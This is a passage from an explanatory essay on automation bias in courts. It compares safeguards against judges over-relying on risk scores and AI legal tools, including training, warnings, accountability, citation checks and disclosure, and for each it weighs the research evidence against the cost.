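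Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, then tested whether human review would remove this difference. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

Overall, human review closed the gap even when the human did very little. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

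It is odd that minimal review was enough if people care about thoroughness. They may assume that any human involvement makes the result more accurate. The experiment's design may also have contributed. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an abstract for a talk on an earlier version of the research, describes an experiment in which each participant assessed only one kind of court. People who read about a brief review might have rated it lower if they had also read about a thorough one.

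The experiments measured how fair the procedure seemed to members of the public, not whether the reviewer would have caught an error. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A defendant who believes a judge has properly reviewed his score has less reason to ask his lawyer to check it. If a court evaluated its oversight by public confidence, a judge who only glanced at the recommendation might rate as well as one who read the whole file.

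## Which safeguards reduce which error

A court that wants judges to check AI recommendations carefully can train them, warn them, hold them accountable, add a second reviewer or change what the aid shows. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the causes of automation bias under users, technical design and organisations. Most of the experiments below tested safeguards aimed at users.

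No safeguard can remove more errors than the aid adds. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, risk tools have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions, so some courts may have little to gain from safeguards. In Dane County, the printout added at most about six errors per 100 bail decisions. If staff had spent ten minutes checking each case, or about 17 hours per 100 cases, and had caught all six, they would have spent nearly three hours per error prevented. If the printout had added only two errors per 100 decisions, they would have spent more than eight hours on each. Eight hours of staff time is little compared with a month of needless jail, but the time is well spent only if the check can reveal the error.

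### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested three safeguards at once on the flight simulator with 144 new students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

She divided the students into three training groups. The first learned that they could check each directive against the gauges and the map, and the second learned that they had to. The third also learned that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Separately, half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

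| Training | Wrong directives followed, of six |
|---|---|
| Students could verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students must verify, and learned about both errors | 2.59 |

Students who had the errors explained to them followed a third fewer wrong directives than those given the usual training, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The "Verify" prompt and the addition of a second person made no significant difference to commission errors. None of the safeguards Skitka tested reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

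The evidence for the training is weaker than her report suggests. She gives an F statistic of 12.80, but her averages and the spread of the scores imply a value of about 3.8. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. A value of 3.8 is still above the significance threshold of about 3.1, but it does not establish that explaining the errors worked better than only telling students they must verify.

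The difference between the two errors makes sense. A trained user can check a wrong directive because it appears on the screen. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the user has to watch the gauges constantly. The "Verify" prompt was even less likely to help with omissions, because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive.

It is more surprising that adding a second person didn't help. Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average. If two students missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events of six, but the pairs showed no such improvement. One reason may be that the second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve. People may also make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made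 more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

In a companion study in a NASA simulator, automation bias persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews, though the study had no pilots working alone for comparison. Explaining omission and commission errors had helped the students but did not help the pilots. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, although it may reduce one kind of error in beginners.

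Courts already use both safeguards. The instructors in the Pakistan trial told judges repeatedly to check JudgeGPT's answers against the sources, and Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft. If each clerk assumes that the other has compared the draft with the record, two reviews may catch little more than one. The second clerk would be more useful with a separate task, such as listing the parties and declarations from the docket before seeing the draft. An opposing lawyer has a stronger reason than either clerk to catch a mistake, because her client loses if she misses it.

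### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka's group, 181 non-pilots worked with an imperfect aid. Some knew they would be held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for how quickly they responded. Accountability for accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed did not help.

Many courts make judges answerable for speed, because their superiors see only how many cases they resolve. An AI tool that drafts orders quickly raises that number whether or not the judge checks the drafts. If a court buys a tool to clear a backlog and expects judges to spend all the time it saves on new cases, they have no time left for checking.

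Evidence that accountability reduces professionals' errors is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling some airline pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

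Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough either. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied people who shortlisted job applicants with an AI system's recommendations. Participants who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not check the system's output more thoroughly than those who received only general information. Guidelines that hold judges solely responsible for their orders, like those by Dixon and colleagues, are more like this reminder than a requirement to explain a decision to someone.

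The earlier rule for when to check shows how much accountability a court might need. Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a check reveals 80% of errors, and the burden of checking is 0.5. A judge acting only in her own interests will check if an uncaught error would harm her by more than 0.5/(0.02 × 0.8), or about 31. In the earlier example, the harm to her was 10. Monthly audits could close some of that gap. Staff could recalculate a random sample of risk scores, find the false entries, and ask the judges who relied on them what they had checked.

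Auditing how judges check AI recommendations is safer than auditing the outcomes of their decisions. Judges who are held to account only for crimes by people they released can protect themselves by detaining more people. Penalties for particular decisions would also threaten judicial independence. A confidential report to the judge avoids most of that threat but weakens accountability.

### Warnings about the aid

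The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required written warnings with every COMPAS score used at sentencing. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested these warnings with 878 Americans who had jury experience. Participants decided on bail with the help of a machine prediction. Their cases were real and drawn from a set of 50 in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

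The warnings changed how likely participants thought a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the people who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the warnings were in plain language and added that machine predictions were not very accurate.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then gave participants feedback and paid them for correct answers, but this had only a small and uncertain effect. Adding strong graphic warnings did make participants follow the machine less, but in the wrong cases, because they became more reluctant to follow its advice when it was closer to the truth.

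These participants were not judges, and they made bail decisions, whereas the Wisconsin court was concerned with sentencing. Still, the result shows a weakness in any warning that is the same for every case. A judge may learn from it that scores are often wrong, but not whether the score in this case is wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 bail cases, the aid added 35 errors and prevented 40, so the judge made 125 errors instead of 130. A warning that halved the aid's influence in every case would halve both numbers, so the aid would cause fewer errors but the judge's total would rise to 127.5.

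Warnings have worked better in other settings. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who learned about a system's possible errors checked its output more thoroughly, and that people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in a medical context, in which warnings made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. The effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between false positives and false negatives. Warned participants still made more errors than people who had no AI.

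Whether users have anything to check may explain part of the difference. A warning raises the user's estimate of *p*, the chance that the aid is wrong. The warning is useful if she can then check an applicant's file and find the mistake. No file can settle whether a defendant will reoffend, so a warned juror can only trust the prediction a little less. By this reasoning, a court's warnings should point to things a judge can verify. For example, "Compare the missed court dates with the docket" would be more useful than "some studies have questioned this tool's accuracy".

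### Changing what the aid shows

An aid can supply information without recommending what to do. Earlier evidence on whether this reduces automation bias was mixed, but a wrong recommendation can make decisions less accurate. In one experiment, people decided correctly 89% of the time without an aid but only 70% of the time when the aid's recommendation was wrong, a commission effect of 19 percentage points.

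A court using the PSA could easily print the nine factors and the scores without the recommendation from the local matrix, because the scores and the recommended conditions come from separate steps. Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that this change would affect decisions. But it would remove good recommendations as well as bad ones, and some defendants might lose the lenient bail that a recommendation would have encouraged. It also would not reduce omission errors, because a report without a recommendation would still leave out the death threat.

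Kupfer and colleagues recommend another option, showing users less aggregated data, which is closer to the original facts than a single summary figure. Their evidence is thin. Participants with highly aggregated data spent less time on the summary part of the display, which could mean either that they relied on it without much thought or that it was quicker to read.

An aid can also display its confidence level for each answer. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that automation bias tends to increase when users lack this information for individual cases. For a risk score, a court could replace a number such as "5 out of 6" with the observed rate, such as "of people with this score, 48% were arrested again", which makes the uncertainty plainer. Confidence is harder to express for a research tool, and a misleading figure would be worse than none. If one in ten answers labelled "high confidence"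 is wrong, judges may still check them less than unlabelled ones. Confidence levels also reveal little about omissions. A tool's high confidence in the four cases it found can be justified even if it missed a fifth that decides the dispute.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the particular user. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with constant advice. Such a system could reduce commission errors by withholding advice that would probably mislead. But a judge who gets no advice may assume that the system found no problem with her decision, when it only predicted that advice would not help. A court that adopted such a system would need to explain this to judges and then test whether omission errors rose.

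### Recording a view before seeing the score

A court could withhold the risk report until the judge has read the file and entered a provisional decision, which she could change after seeing the score. In principle, this should reduce omission errors most, because a low score could not lead her to stop reading before she reaches contrary evidence in the file, such as a threat.

The experiments only partly support having people judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation. Green and Chen found that people who judged first made more accurate predictions overall, but Agudo and colleagues found that judging first gave little lasting protection once people had seen a wrong verdict from the AI. Neither experiment tested whether judging first helps people find more of the relevant evidence in a long file.

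Recording a first view would also create evidence that courts and researchers lack, even if it does not improve decisions. If a judge enters "release" and changes it to "detain" after seeing a score of 6, the score probably changed her mind. A defendant with a false entry on his report could point to the recorded change instead of trying to infer the score's influence from her written reasons. Across many cases, the court could calculate how often judges changed a decision towards a score that later proved to contain an error.

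Requiring judges to record a first view before they see the score takes time. Two more minutes per case would add 80 minutes to a list of 40 bail hearings. Judges in a hurry might enter "detain" for everyone, or glance at the charge and guess, and a careless first view would protect nobody. A judge who has recorded a view may also be slower to accept a correct score. The court could require a first view only in closer or more serious cases, but it would have to choose those cases without using the score, for example by the charge.

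### Checking citations

Checking a citation independently means looking it up in a database that does not rely on the tool's answer and reading the relevant passage. The Wisconsin State Law Library similarly suggests that members of the public ask the AI tool where it found the information and then check those sources themselves. Only the second step verifies the information, because a tool that has produced a fake case can also produce a fake source.

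Looking up citations addresses commission errors. It would have exposed the invented cases in Georgia and in both Indian rulings, and it takes little time. The main difficulty is making sure it happens every time. Judge Neals's chambers already had citation-checking software and several reviews, but the draft went through none of them. A filing system that blocked an order until someone had recorded the checks would have been harder to bypass.

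Reading each cited passage takes longer than confirming that the case exists, but it also catches invented quotations and misstated holdings, like those in Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion. Software that only confirms whether a case exists misses these errors and can cause omission errors of its own. A clerk who sees 20 green ticks may read fewer of the 20 cases, just as film readers seem to have searched less when the software left a mammogram unmarked.

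Suppose a hypothetical batch of draft orders cites ten invented cases and misdescribes 20 others. Without software, a clerk finds eight of the invented cases and 12 of the misdescribed ones, for a total of 20 errors. The software then flags all ten invented cases, but the clerk feels reassured, reads less, and finds only eight of the misdescribed ones. She catches 18 errors instead of 20 even though the software worked perfectly.

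A court can reduce this risk by having the software show what it has not checked. A message such as "The case exists; nobody has compared its holding with this order" gives the clerk less false reassurance than a tick. The clerk should also do some of her reading before seeing the software's results.

### Searching for what is missing

Finding a case that an order leaves out requires a second search that can find what the first one missed. If two searches each miss 20% of the relevant cases and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If the second search puts the same question to the same tool, it may miss exactly the same cases, so the combined miss rate stays close to 20%. A clerk should therefore use a different database and different search terms, preferably before reading the first answer.

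Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many relevant cases are still missing. Suppose the first finds eight relevant cases and the second finds six, including four of those eight. The second search found half of the first search's cases, so it probably found about half of all relevant cases, which implies a total of about 12. Together the searches found ten different cases, so about two are probably still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same well-known cases, which is likely in law.

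A judge cannot run a full second search for every minor order. She might reserve it for when a question decides the case, a party has no lawyer, or the relevant law has changed recently.

Searching for omissions can take much less work with risk scores, because everyone knows in advance what the PSA leaves out. The report could include a short list of these facts: threats, weapons, probation, injuries, and domestic violence. The judge could also ask each lawyer at the hearing, "What important fact does this report not include?" The prosecutor has a reason to mention the threat to the former girlfriend, and the defence lawyer has a reason to mention two broken legs. The open question is worth asking even with a printed list, because a judge may stop looking once she reaches the end of the list, as can happen with other aids.

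### Telling the parties

A judge can tell the parties which tool she used and show them its output before she rules. The parties can then correct a false entry, look up a citation or point out an argument that a summary left out. In New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia, disclosure before the ruling could have let the parties prevent the errors they found afterwards.

Disclosure to the parties mainly reduces commission errors, because they can check what they see. It can also reduce omission errors when the parties are likely to notice what is missing, such as a defendant's injury or an argument his lawyer made.

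The *Wisconsin* page of an online tracker of legal AI rules describes a standing order in the family division of the Waukesha County court that requires disclosure of AI use, independent review, and citation checks certified under penalty of perjury. The tracker also reports that a court in Kenosha County sanctioned the district attorney in February 2026 for undisclosed AI use and invented citations.

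Telling the parties only that the judge used AI would do little to help them. They need the factors behind a score, or the authorities and searches behind a research memo. Judges may object that their preparatory work is confidential, as a clerk's memo is. To address this, a judge could disclose the authorities and factual statements she intends to rely on without revealing her reasoning. The parties would also need time to respond, which a court can reasonably give them in a civil dispute but may be unable to give at a bail hearing held the day after an arrest. Disclosure also works poorly for people without lawyers, who may not know how to check a legal citation.

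### Arguing against the aid

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to make users think harder about a recommendation. A reflection machine is software that questions the user's decision, and a defeater is a reason to doubt the aid's answer. Both deliberately add some effort to the decision. They are meant to reduce errors that occur when users don't look at the evidence and errors that occur when users look at it but defer to the aid anyway.

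For the 22-year-old, the software might prompt the judge to identify which entry would change his scores most if it were false. Without the missed court date, his failure-to-appear total would fall from 4 to 2, so the judge would know to check the docket. For a research memo, the software might prompt her to find the strongest case on the other side. The first prompt targets a commission error, and the second might lead her to a precedent that the tool omitted.

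Jovchevski and colleagues expect these designs to reduce both forms of bias, but they make a philosophical argument and did not run a trial. Skitka's "Verify" prompt gives reason to doubt this, since students could ignore it without consequence. A question that requires a specific written answer is harder to ignore, but a judge could still paste in the same answer every time, as she could with a standard paragraph about COMPAS.

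If the same language model writes both the memo and the objections to it, both will omit any precedent the model never received. The judge may then feel that she has heard the other side when she has heard only the part the tool retrieved. A good counterargument can also lead her to reject correct advice. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges already rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, so a court that asks judges to challenge the tool should monitor which defendants' recommendations they reject.

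### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining both errors in training | Commission | Helped students but not pilots; students' omissions did not change | Training time |
| A general prompt to verify | Neither | No effect among students | Almost none |
| A second person | Neither, if both rely on the same aid and on each other | No benefit for student pairs; bias persisted in pilot crews | Another person's time |
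| Accountability for accuracy | Both | Helped 181 non-pilots; imposing it did not significantly change pilots' performance | Audits, and some risk to judicial independence |
| General warnings | Commission | *Loomis* warnings did not change bail decisions; warnings in a medical context helped partly | Users may reject good advice |
| Information without a recommendation | Commission | A review found less bias; one small experiment found no clear difference | Loss of good recommendations |
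| Displayed confidence | Commission | A review found more bias without it | False reassurance if the figures are wrong |
| Advice only when likely to help | Commission | Better decisions in one large experiment | Users may misread the absence of advice |
| A recorded view before the score | Omission, and possibly commission | Mixed results for accuracy; the experiments did not test searching a long file | Minutes per case |
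| Independent citation checks | Commission | Would have exposed the invented cases in Georgia and India | Minutes per citation, longer to read each case; software can cause omissions |
| A separate search for what is missing | Omission | Follows from how independent searches combine | Most of the time the tool saved |
| Disclosure to the parties | Commission, and some omissions | Parties found the errors in three American cases | Delay, and less benefit for people without lawyers |
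| Arguing against the aid | Both, in principle | A design proposal | Time, and some loss of good advice |
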